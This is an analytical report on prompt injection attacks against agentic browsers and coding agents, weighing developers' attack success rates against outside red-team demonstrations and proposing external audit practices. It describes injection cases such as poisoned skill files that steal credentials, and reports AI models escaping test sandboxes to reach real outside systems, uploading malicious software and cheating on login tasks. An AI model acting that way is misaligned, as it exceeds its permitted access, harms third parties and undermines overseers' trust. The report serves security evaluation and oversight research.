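*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, divides an agentic browser into four zones: the chat, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits and the rest of the internet. The dangers arise when data moves between zones without adequate controls. A prompt injection test involves some of those movements, but it measures only whether the model obeyed the injected instructions.

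### Do the attacks contradict the developers' rates?

| Finding | Reported to developers | Main weak point | Could an injection test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington, four products | Early 2026 | Agents can read across sites | Only if an injection succeeded |
| Zenity, Atlas | January 2026 | Filters that judge appearances | Yes, with similar attacks |
| Zenity, Claude in Chrome | December 2025 and January 2026 | Model obeys an email; script tool lacks approval | Partly |
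| LayerX, six products | October 2025 to January 2026 | Model accepts a false context | Yes, with similar attacks |
| Manifold, Claude in Chrome | 2026 | Extension's handling of commands | No |
| Forever Security, five coding assistants | July to September 2026 | Loosened browser rules | Mostly no |

The last two rows don't conflict with any published attack success rate. Anthropic's browser test runs in the Cowork harness, so a perfect score doesn't rule out a serious vulnerability in the Chrome extension.

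Zenity's attack on Claude is the hardest to reconcile with the developer's own test results. Zenity reported it in December 2025, a month after Anthropic had announced that attacks on Opus 4.5 in the browser succeeded about 1% of the time. Anthropic explained at the time that this rate came from an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The same model and safeguards later failed 16.7% of the time against professional red-teamers' attacks, so it is not surprising that a capable outside team succeeded.

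The zero attack success rates that Anthropic reported for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in 2026 come from tests of newer models with the action classifier on. The classifier might well have blocked a script that had nothing to do with summarising email. Zenity wrote in August that the weaknesses "persist to this day", but didn't say which model it retested, whether the classifier was on or how often the attack worked. Running the same email 100 times against the current extension and publishing the count would show how often the attack still works. A few successes would show that Anthropic's zero rates don't extend to this attack, but wouldn't make its count of 0 in 110 wrong.

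OpenAI's failure rate of 0.21% is for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. Zenity had attacked the Atlas browser months earlier, by January, and OpenAI had scheduled Atlas for retirement on 9 August. The demonstrations show that OpenAI's earlier defences could fail, which the company had never denied.

Perplexity has not published a comparable rate for Comet. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of released agents, found no published safety evaluation specific to Comet and no third-party testing, although Perplexity had published research on resisting injections. The outside attacks are therefore most of the public evidence about Comet. They are a poor basis for comparing it with Claude or Atlas, and the lack of a published rate should not count in Comet's favor.

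Safeguards probably explain less than the dates do. The outside researchers attacked released products with their standard protections, so their results are closer to ordinary use than a developer's run with everything switched off. The main exception is that the University of Washington let Claude act without asking for approval.

### What one working attack proves

A working attack proves that a failure is possible in that version under those conditions, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 2.5% to 100% after one success in one attempt, and about 0.03% to 5.4% after one success in 100 attempts. LayerX and Zenity don't report how many times they tried their main attacks, so readers can't calculate an interval for them.

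Even a count would need careful interpretation, because researchers revise an attack until it works and then publish the version that did. Zenity's account of Atlas includes pages that the browser flagged immediately and a couple of days of failed attempts on the purchase button. Whether the final attack works nearly every time or only occasionally, its success rate is little evidence of how well the average attack works.

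For some decisions, one demonstrated attack is enough evidence. A bank deciding whether to let staff use a browser agent while logged in to its payment system needs to know whether theft is possible and how much an attacker could take. A demonstration shows this better than a success rate can, because it follows the attack through to the stolen account. A buyer choosing between two agents needs attack success rates measured under the same conditions.

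### Commercial interests and FrontierBreach

Most of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against the attacks they publish. Zenity announced $125 million in new funding in the week of its Black Hat talk, and its summary of the event, Zenity (2026), ends with an invitation to book a product demonstration. LayerX launched a product to secure agentic browsers in February, four months before its report, according to TechIntelPro's *LayerX Launches Agentic Browser Protection Solution* (2026).

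This incentive affects which results reach the public, because a security company has little reason to publicize a failed attempt to attack a browser. It doesn't make the published attacks false, and a developer can check them by trying to reproduce them. Google patched what Zenity sent it. News reports can also add errors. SC Media wrote that Atlas got Rufus to swap a cheap item for an Xbox, but in Zenity Labs' own account, the order was for a tablet that Rufus misdescribed as an Xbox.

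Gifts from Microsoft partly supported the university study by Roesner and Kohlbrenner, which found Microsoft's Edge among the safer products. However, the results show that Edge was safer because Copilot couldn't act on pages at all, and the test pages are public, so anyone can repeat the work.

The security vendor PromptArmor, which works on the risks of buying AI from outside suppliers, built a benchmark called *FrontierBreach* rather than a single demonstration. The company took realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and inserted attacks based on ones its own researchers had discovered. The benchmark tests models, not the browsers that people install.

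| Model | Attack success rate, with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

The headline figure of 34.9% is an average over 21 models. It excludes Gemini 4 Carbon, the most robust model on the list, but including it would lower the average only to 33.4%. The average is a poor guide for a buyer choosing a particular model, because the figures for individual models range from 2.4% to 91.4%.

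PromptArmor advertises that its benchmark achieves the highest attack success rates on leading models from every provider, so it has an incentive to report high rates, while developers have an incentive to report low ones. Yet for the models that appear in both benchmarks, PromptArmor's results are not far from Gray Swan's rates within 15 attempts, and both put Sol well behind Opus 5 and Astra. The two benchmarks rank Opus 5 and Astra in opposite orders, but PromptArmor's margins of error are too wide to show which is better. Its percentages all fit a total of 210 test cases, and if some of those are repeated runs of the same scenario, the real margins are wider still.

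### Refusals, patches and disputes

Companies' bug-reporting programmes are meant for flaws that an engineer can fix, but many of these reports describe something else. *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026), the abstract of a talk by Zenity's co-founder, calls the permissions behind the attacks "design choices, not vulnerabilities". Anthropic closed Zenity's first report as informative, which doesn't necessarily mean it denied that the attack worked. This was still a poor outcome for a report of account takeover, because a developer needs working attacks for its next test.

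OpenAI declined the University of Washington's report because it lacked a complete injection attack. The agent can read across sites whether or not a report includes such an attack, though requiring one is a defensible rule for paying bounties. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity hadn't answered when the researchers wrote their paper, though the University of Washington later announced that Perplexity had declined the report.

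Decisions can be inconsistent within one company. Anthropic declined Forever Security's 23 July report about Claude Desktop, citing the prompt that asks users whether they trust a project, but accepted a report that another firm, Noma Security, filed the next day. Microsoft declined for the same reason. VS Code and Codex still had no fix on 29 October. The researcher behind the work told Help Net Security that everyone clicks "Trust" because the tool is useless otherwise.

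Researchers and developers also disagree about what counts as a patch. Zenity wrote that the Atlas attack had no patch, and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* called it unpatched. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts*, OpenAI said it had deployed an update earlier in the year to address the issue and had carried the protections over to its new ChatGPT app. Both can be right if the update stopped that particular attack but left the agent able to act on any logged-in site.

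A failed attempt to repeat an attack is stronger evidence of a fix than the developer's statement that it has fixed the flaw. According to Particle.news' *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix*, Zenity reported its findings on Perplexity's Comet in October 2025 and got past the January fix. Perplexity then issued further patches in February. In a similar case, described in Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), Anthropic had closed two reports as resolved, but the researchers found that its fix limited what an outside extension could ask Claude to do and did not check who sent the requests.

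The security company SquareX said that a hidden interface in Perplexity's Comet browser could run commands on a user's computer. Perplexity called the report "entirely false" and part of a wider problem of fake security research, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*. Zenity later took over a computer through Comet, but this doesn't settle the dispute because the attack relied on Comet's access to local files rather than the interface SquareX described.

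### Attacks on real users

None of these reports identifies a member of the public who lost money or data to a hijacked browser agent. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* (2026) states that the Zenity research did not confirm widespread exploitation. However, the OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, describes the Black Hat findings as "causing significant harm" to users. Those findings were demonstrations, so counts of real attacks drawn from such databases need to be checked against the underlying reports.

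Criminals have attacked other kinds of agents. Zenity found a live campaign in a public registry of skill files for coding agents. The attackers copied legitimate skills, let the copies build up a clean record and then added instructions to search for passwords and cloud credentials. The affected family of skills had more than a million installs in total before the hosts removed it, but that is not a count of victims. In Saban's laboratory test, attacks also worked best through skill files.

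The lack of known victims among browser users is only mildly reassuring, because the owner of the building firm might never connect a stolen invoice with a morning's email summary. Developers are better placed to know about attacks. Anthropic says the library of attacks it trains Claude against includes some from real-world monitoring, which suggests it has seen attempts in actual use. It hasn't published how many there were or whether any succeeded.

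## How a developer's control over a test can bias its result

A developer that tests its own agent decides which parts of the product to attack and what to report, decisions that outside researchers make for themselves in their own tests. Each decision can change the attack success rate, so a developer could publish a misleadingly low rate without stating anything false or even meaning to mislead.

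### Decisions that can lower the rate

The table lists six such decisions, each with a case from the developers' own documents, mainly Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6. These cases are not evidence of manipulation. Most are visible only because the company published both figures.

| Decision | A choice that lowers the rate | A published case |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Include more tasks on which the agent is strong | Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts: 4.1% for computer use, 0% for tool use |
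| Attacker | Keep using an attacker that newer models can resist | Opus 5 in coding: 2.68% of attempts with the older Shade, 90.93% with the newer one |
| Configuration | Use safer settings than many customers do | Opus 5 on the desktop: 0.18% of attempts with extended reasoning, 3.57% without |
| When to stop | Allow only a few attempts | Opus 4.6 on the desktop: 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
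| What to publish | Report the test with the better score | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0% failures on one injection test, 9.0% on another |
| When to retire a test | Drop a test that might show a weakness | The test with 9.0% failures: no score for GPT-6 Astra |

The choice of scenarios changes the average even if every individual result is correct. Fable 5.1's overall result on Gray Swan's benchmark was 1.0%, but it would have been 0.3% or lower without the computer-use scenarios. A developer could truthfully present the lower figure as the result for coding and tool use.

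A developer that decides when to stop testing also decides how many versions of a model to test. Suppose a company tests ten snapshots of a model on 110 scenarios and releases the one with the lowest attack success rate. If the true rate is 5% for every snapshot and the results vary independently, the lowest measured rate will be about 2.1% on average. The company ran each test correctly, but picking the lowest result more than halved the measured rate. Testing the chosen snapshot again on new scenarios would remove this bias.

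How well GPT-5.6 Sol appears to resist attacks depends on which test results OpenAI publishes. In the main GPT-5.6 card, Sol scored 100% against attacks on connectors, which link the model to services such as email, and 91.0% against a stronger set of attacks aimed at search and function-calling (the use of software tools). OpenAI added a third result to that card on 3 August. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, it showed that 3.77% of indirect attacks on Sol succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card published on 6 August for an updated version in ChatGPT, mentions both connector attacks and those aimed at search and function-calling, but its table gives only the connector score, again 100%. Across these documents, the failure rates for models called GPT-5.6 Sol were 0%, 3.77% and 9.0%, depending on the test.

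OpenAI later retired the connector and function-calling tests, saying that recent models had saturated them. That was plainly true of the connector test. On the function-calling test, the GPT-5.6 card lists 91.0% for Sol and 94.6% for the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra, and leaves GPT-5.5's score blank. Astra may well score close to 100%, but readers can't check because OpenAI gives no final figure in Astra's card. Retiring a test doesn't always make the developer's results look better. Anthropic's published rates rose sharply when it replaced its easy browser test with harder ones.

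### Training and testing with the same attacker

OpenAI uses GPT-Red, its automated attacker, to generate attacks for training new models and then to help grade those models, and it discloses both uses. Training on an attacker's successes is a good way to make a model safer, but tests with the same attacker are then a poor measure of how much safer the model has become.

Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses and an attacker can find 60 of them. Training then removes 57 of those 60. The same attacker now finds only three, a fall of 95%, although 43 weaknesses remain. A different attacker with a 60% chance of finding any given weakness would have found about 60 before training and would find about 26 afterwards, a fall of 57%. The 57% figure is a much better guide to how the model would fare against a new attacker.

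In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in a test that used new environments but not a new attacker.

GPT-Red is a better test than the attacker in the invented example because it revises its attacks as the model responds, so a model can't pass by memorizing old ones. OpenAI also trained it against many different defending models, because in early experiments an attacker that faced only one tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. GPT-Red evidently finds some of the same weaknesses as outsiders, since other researchers independently discovered one of its attacks, which uses text that imitates the model's own reasoning.

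But training and testing may share the limits that OpenAI placed on GPT-Red. In each training task, GPT-Red can alter one tool response or a few ordinary files, but not privileged files such as AGENTS.md, which holds a user's standing instructions for a coding agent. If a model were weak against malicious instruction files, neither its training nor a test with the same limits would be likely to reveal that weakness. This could matter in practice, since the weak point in Saban's tests was skill files, which also give coding agents instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

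### What held-out tests add

The usual remedy is to hold some material out of training and use it only for testing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the entire domain of agentic coding.

GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these held-out sets, and 89% in the set where it did best. A model with an average failure rate of 3.77% can therefore still fail against 11% to almost 50% of attacks when they are harder or less familiar. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 had overfitted to its training, because OpenAI chose some of these attacks for their strength, and grading errors also keep scores below 100%.

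Two other tests used the 2025 Gray Swan competition. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in a copy of the competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. When OpenAI replayed the human-written attacks from the competition, none worked, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. The GPT-Red test had new scenarios but the same attacker, and the replayed attacks were a fixed list written against older models.

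None of these tests used an adaptive attacker that had not been used in training. OpenAI did use such attackers in its jailbreak tests of Astra, and described them as quite different from those it had trained against. It could do the same in tests with hidden instructions.

Even that would only partly solve the problem. The developer would still choose what to hold out, and attackers built by one team are likely to reflect the same ideas. A held-out test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a company keeps adjusting its models until they do well on the test, it gradually fits them to that test, even if no model ever trains on its contents.

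### The case for trusting developers

Developers can examine evidence that outsiders can't, including their own training environments. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that the tasks that had rewarded Claude for guessing credentials opened on a login screen without supplying a password. It then built a test from environments that had not had this fault in training. Every production Claude model in the test tried to guess login details in 100% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 tried more serious ways around the login in about 20%. After an audit, Anthropic concluded that around half of its computer-use training environments encouraged cheating or left room for it, and temporarily removed them from future training.

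An outside tester could have discovered the guessing but could hardly have traced it to the training environments. Anthropic's access let it find the problem during training, months before a customer could have reported it. Anthropic still released a model that guessed, but it had no obvious commercial reason to publish the 100% figure.

Developers also risk embarrassment if their figures are wrong, because anyone with a subscription can attack a released product, and the security companies that do so are eager to publicize what they find. This risk discourages false figures more than it discourages test design choices that favour the developer, because a successful attack on the product doesn't show that the developer's test was unfair.

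Developers have an incentive to report low attack success rates because low rates help sell their agents. Readers also can't see the tests that a company ran but didn't publish, so a company that published half of its bad results would look much like one that published them all. Unflattering results in a system card are therefore weaker evidence of candour than they seem.

### Incidents that internal tests missed

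Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Fable 5.1 that recent incidents "were caught by external evaluators, not by these internal evaluations". Those internal evaluations are part of the card's alignment assessment, which tests for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as lying, cheating or escaping from a sandbox. The prompt injection tests are in a separate chapter, so Anthropic is not admitting that outsiders found injection attacks that its browser and desktop tests had missed.

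In one of the incidents, a partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox. This happened in one of thousands of trials, when the model submitted code to a compiler that ran outside the sandbox. The fault was in the partner's environment, so Anthropic's tests could not have exposed it. The incident is a good reason to test agents in many environments, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic's own results were biased.

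The other incidents were more serious, and Anthropic has given differing accounts of who caught them. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. In three cases, Claude had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of outside organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

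All three cases occurred in hacking exercises built by Irregular, one of Anthropic's testing partners. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to this account, Anthropic discovered the incidents in its own review with Irregular, and neither company had known about the open connection. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. Yet the Fable 5.1 card links to this account when it credits external evaluators. Perhaps Anthropic meant that tests in a partner's environment revealed the incidents. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of them.

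Anthropic's next report on these incidents shows that a developer's first account can be too favourable without being dishonest. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude's written reasoning had repeatedly called the real systems simulated. In a later assessment, it reran parts of the worst case, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public library. Clearer signs that the internet was real barely changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and biased reasoning by the models, and says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

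Anthropic's July search also missed a fourth break-in, which dated from January. In August, while assembling transcripts for a review by METR, an independent evaluation organization, the company found the break-in in a batch that the search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

All of this happened in hacking tests with the usual cyber safeguards off, so it is weak evidence about how browser agents behave in ordinary use. There is much stronger support here for the conclusion that a capable developer can miss serious failures even when it searches its own records in good faith.

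### Who pays the tester

An outside tester may still depend on the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that organizations assessing advanced AI get most of their funding from philanthropy and payments from AI companies. When auditors compete for contracts from the companies they audit, they may become rubber stamps, sometimes without realizing it. Even an unpaid assessor may fear that publishing harsh findings will lose it access to the next model, because developers take part voluntarily.

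Developers can also set conditions for outside tests, and Anthropic's go beyond keeping its classifiers on. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes asking every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These precautions are sensible after break-ins from a partner's environment, but they also let the company under test decide part of how outsiders may test it.

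Brundage and colleagues list several other possible sources of money: insurers, funds run by regulators, business customers in high-risk industries, and a levy on the AI industry. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. That incentive covers only insured losses, so it may do little about other harms. They don't recommend any one arrangement because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work. Many of the paper's authors belong to organizations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing.

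### Evidence from pollution audits and drug trials

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the most direct evidence on payment, from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution for the state regulator. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups and kept the existing system for one. For the other, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a separate team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

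Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the reformed system were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories they audited cut their emissions.

The experiment shows that an outside audit can be badly misleading when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. It doesn't show how much payment alone mattered, because the researchers changed several things together. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. A second team can expose a false emissions reading by measuring the factory's emissions again. Bias is harder to detect in tests of AI agents, because two honest testers can get very different attack success rates for the same agent if they use different attackers. The auditors in Gujarat reported false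 numbers, whereas an AI developer could get a low attack success rate from accurate numbers by making favourable choices about the test.

Research on drug trials addresses that problem more closely. The systematic review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) examined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

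The sponsored studies did no worse than the others on standard checks of method, and they did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. The bias therefore probably came from decisions those checks don't cover, such as which rival treatment to use for comparison and which results to publish. AI developers make similar decisions when they choose an attacker or leave a test out of a system card, so their results can also be biased even when their methods are sound.

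The 27% can't be used to correct an attack success rate, because it refers to how often studies favoured the product. Some of the difference may also have causes other than bias, since companies may prefer to sponsor trials of products they already expect to work. But drug companies usually have to register trials in advance and show their data to a regulator. AI developers face no comparable requirement for prompt injection tests, which leaves more room for selective reporting.

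### Developers' results beside outside results

There appears to be no published study in which a developer and an outside body separately tested the same agent with the same scenarios, attacker and settings. As a result, nobody has measured the bias in developers' tests of computer-use and browser-use agents, and even its direction is uncertain.

In the nearest available comparison, the failure rate fell from Sol to Astra by a factor of about 18 in OpenAI's own test of indirect injection, but only by a factor of about three on Gray Swan's benchmark. OpenAI's figure is the failure rate per attempt, while Gray Swan's is the rate within 15 attempts. Astra's 0.21% per attempt in OpenAI's test would produce at most about 3.2% within 15 attempts, but Gray Swan measured 8.5%. To reach that rate, Astra must have failed in at least 0.57% of attempts, nearly three times the rate in OpenAI's test.

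In Anthropic's case, the outside test was easier than its own. Even excluding handovers to older models, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in about 0.9% of attempts in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, compared with 0.07% on Gray Swan's benchmark.

The tests used different attacks and tasks, so neither gap measures bias. Astra's result could mean that training against GPT-Red taught it to resist GPT-Red in particular, or that Gray Swan's attacks were harder for it. To separate these explanations, OpenAI could give an outside team the same version of Astra and the scenarios from OpenAI's test, let the team use its own attacker, and agree beforehand to publish both results.

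## What external verification requires

An outside body can verify a developer's claim about its agent by checking the developer's records, rerunning the developer's test or running a new one. People call all three external testing, but they need different access and support different conclusions.

### Records, reruns and new tests

An outsider checks records by reading the logs and internal reports behind a published figure and talking to the staff who produced it. This can show whether the developer counted correctly and labelled its settings properly, and whether it left out any unfavourable runs. It can't reveal a weakness that the developer's attacker never looked for.

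METR, which Anthropic engaged to investigate the break-ins during its hacking tests, has reviewed company records several times. In March 2026, it assessed an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, because the model might have recognized them as tests. In its review of a 2025 pilot report, METR had likewise found the evidence reasonably complete and some of the conclusions possibly overconfident. Neither review concerned prompt injection, but in both cases METR could accept the company's evidence and still dispute what the company inferred from it.

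| Kind of verification | What the outsider needs | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking records | Logs, internal reports, staff interviews | The company ran the test as described and reported it fairly | Weaknesses that the test never probed |
| Rerunning the test | The same model, harness, safeguards, scenarios, attacker and checker | The rate is repeatable | Faults and favourable choices built into the test |
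| Running a new test | Access to the agent, preferably with details of its defences | The claim holds for other scenarios or attackers | Why the two results differ |

Rerunning a test reproduces its mistakes along with its results. Rerunning the faulty benchmark that Shaw examined would have confirmed its 62.8% attack success rate, which fell to zero after the benchmark was repaired.

A new test avoids this problem, but its results can be hard to compare with the developer's. If an outside team's attacks succeed in 10% of its own scenarios and the developer's succeeded in 1% of different ones, the developer may still have reported its result accurately. The team could find out why the rates differ by running its attacker on the developer's scenarios and the developer's attacker on the team's scenarios.

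### What a tester must fix or disclose

To reproduce an attack success rate, an outsider needs to know, and be able to restore, everything that could have changed it.

| Item | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The exact version, its reasoning and effort settings, and any other models that may answer in its place |
| Harness | The software version, tools, system prompt and permission mode, and the form in which pages reach the model |
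| Safeguards | Each filter's version and threshold, and whether it was on |
| Scenarios | The full tasks and environments, how the tester selected them, and any that the tester dropped |
| Attacker and budget | The attack text or attacking program, the models it practised on, and its attempts, computing power, feedback and knowledge of the defences |
| Checker | Its code or instructions, the rule for success and its known error rates |
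| Raw logs | Every run, including failures and excluded runs, with the agent's actions and the model that produced each one |

The harness and safeguards are the hardest parts of a commercial product to specify exactly. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which the model stays the same but the system around it changes. A company might relax a filter, enable a new tool or send some users' requests to a different model. An auditor's accurate findings about last month's configuration might then no longer apply to the current product.

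Even if every test condition is held fixed, a rerun will rarely give the same count, because a model's output varies. In Anthropic's computer-use test, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1. If the attempts were independent, a rerun that found none, or as many as seven, would be compatible with that result. The developer and the external verifier should agree beforehand how large a difference would count as a failure to reproduce.

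Outsiders couldn't fully rerun the tests from either company's September card, because Anthropic keeps its scenarios, attacks and logs private and OpenAI omits even the number of scenarios. There are good reasons to keep attack text private, but they don't apply to the number of scenarios.

### Saban's audit of published attacks

Academic results can be just as hard to reproduce. Saban checked six published studies of attacks on computer-use agents to see whether the targeted models were still available in April 2026 and whether the researchers had released their optimized attack text. Saban concludes that nobody can now reproduce the figures in four of the six in full, because a targeted model has been retired and the attack text has not been released.

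That count includes studies whose targets were only partly retired. In Saban's own table, only one of the four, WASP, had lost its target entirely, so counting only full retirements gives one in six. RedTeamCUA had reported results on two models, one of which was still available, and TRAP and MUZZLE each had a mix of retired and available models. TRAP's highest reported rate, 43%, was for DeepSeek-R1, which no company can withdraw because anyone can download its weights. However, none of the four had released its attack text, which prevents an exact rerun even on a model that still exists.

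Of the other two studies, RL-Hammer had released its attacking program but not the text that program produced, and a study of pop-up attacks had released part of its material. The program is a reasonable substitute for the text, although it may write different attacks if run again.

Anthropic's retirement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a target in two of the studies, also kept Saban from testing it as planned. Developers could prevent this by keeping old snapshots available to auditors after withdrawing them from customers. Saban classed Anthropic's own browser results for Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 as reproducible only inside the company, because Anthropic had not released the attacks.

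Saban wants researchers to publish either the full attack text or the program that generates it. This would let others check academic results, but if developers will keep using a test, it would also let them train their agents on the attacks in it.

### Levels of access and assurance

The plan by Brundage and colleagues, published in January 2026, covers audits of whole AI companies. It distinguishes three kinds of access. With *black-box* access, the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs. *Gray-box* access covers some of the system's internals, and *white-box* access covers all of them, including the model's weights. The plan also defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

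| Level | Typical length | Typical access | What the auditor can detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with classifiers on or off; some internal information | Glaring gaps and basic failures | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Gray-box access; samples of test logs; interviews; power to remove every safeguard | Negligence and cherry-picked results | $1 million or more |
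| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process or decision | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 currently infeasible. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits.

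For a claim about browser agents, the important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests but take most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, they also rerun a sample of the company's internal tests and check that the model they received is the one customers use. One way to check the model is to compare statistical profiles of the two models' outputs.

An audit of a whole company could miss its browser agent. An AAL-2 auditor reruns only a sample of tests and assumes the sample is representative, so the prompt injection tests might not be among them. The level alone doesn't show whether an audit covered hijacking, so a buyer who cares about it should check the audit's stated scope.

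The plan's rules on independence cover more than who pays. Lead auditors should hold no direct stake in the company they audit, and their firms should not get much of their income from one client or sell consulting to a company they audit. People who move between an AI company and an auditor should observe a cooling-off period. Auditors should also choose their own metrics and success criteria, and be free to widen an investigation when they find something unexpected. This freedom matters a great deal for agents, because an auditor who must use the developer's attacker can do little more than reproduce the developer's result.

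Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have enough time to design their tests as well as run them, and certificates to lapse when an important assumption stops being true. Under their proposal, the company could correct factual errors in a draft report and have its objections recorded. The board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. The public would get a summary, and the auditor would attest that it was fair. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

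### Restrictions on outside testers

Developers have security reasons to limit access. METR (2026) sorts the information and credentials it handles into four tiers of sensitivity. Access to models without production safeguards is in the third tier, with unreleased models and hidden reasoning. Only details such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents rank higher. An outsider would need this third-tier access to rerun the half of Anthropic's browser test that has safeguards off.

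Anthropic states in its September 2026 card that outside evaluations must now run with its blocking classifiers on, so an older model answers some requests. An outsider who repeated the easier coding test under this rule could learn very little about how Fable 5.1 itself resists attacks, because the older model gave nearly all the responses.

The rule evidently has exceptions, because Anthropic had already resumed outside testing of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards when the card appeared. Claims about the product need to be verified with the classifiers on, because customers have them, but the rule hinders verification of claims about the model alone. Without an exception, it also gives verifiers less access than Brundage and colleagues expect even at AAL-1.

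Outside testers had similar difficulties with the earlier Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, several organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Testing a model through its developer's servers also means sending the developer the test questions, and some of the organizations withheld their private ones because of Anthropic's new data retention policy.

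### Keeping tests useful

CAISI regards the need to keep renewing tests as a central problem in measuring AI security. Keeping the attacks secret makes a test useful for longer, but the public must then trust a test it can't inspect.

One compromise is for a third party to hold the attacks. Gray Swan already does this for its benchmark, but it also sells attack tools to the companies it scores. It would be better for an institute to hold a separate set that no developer has received. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. Auditors could add distinctive marker text to the material, which might later reveal that a model had been trained on it.

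*Secure computing* could replace part of that promise with a technical barrier. A *secure enclave* is a sealed area of a processor that hides the data inside it even from the machine's owner. The developer could load its model into the enclave and the auditor its scenarios, and only the agreed result would come out. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with OpenMined's PySyft software on Nvidia H100 chips. The trial used only small systems that were not in production. A browser agent would be much harder to test this way, because the enclave would also have to protect the data exchanged between the model, its filters and a working browser.

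Confidential log review is further along. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a bad result.

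METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. According to Anthropic, it runs for an initial eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. Both sides must agree to any extension, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

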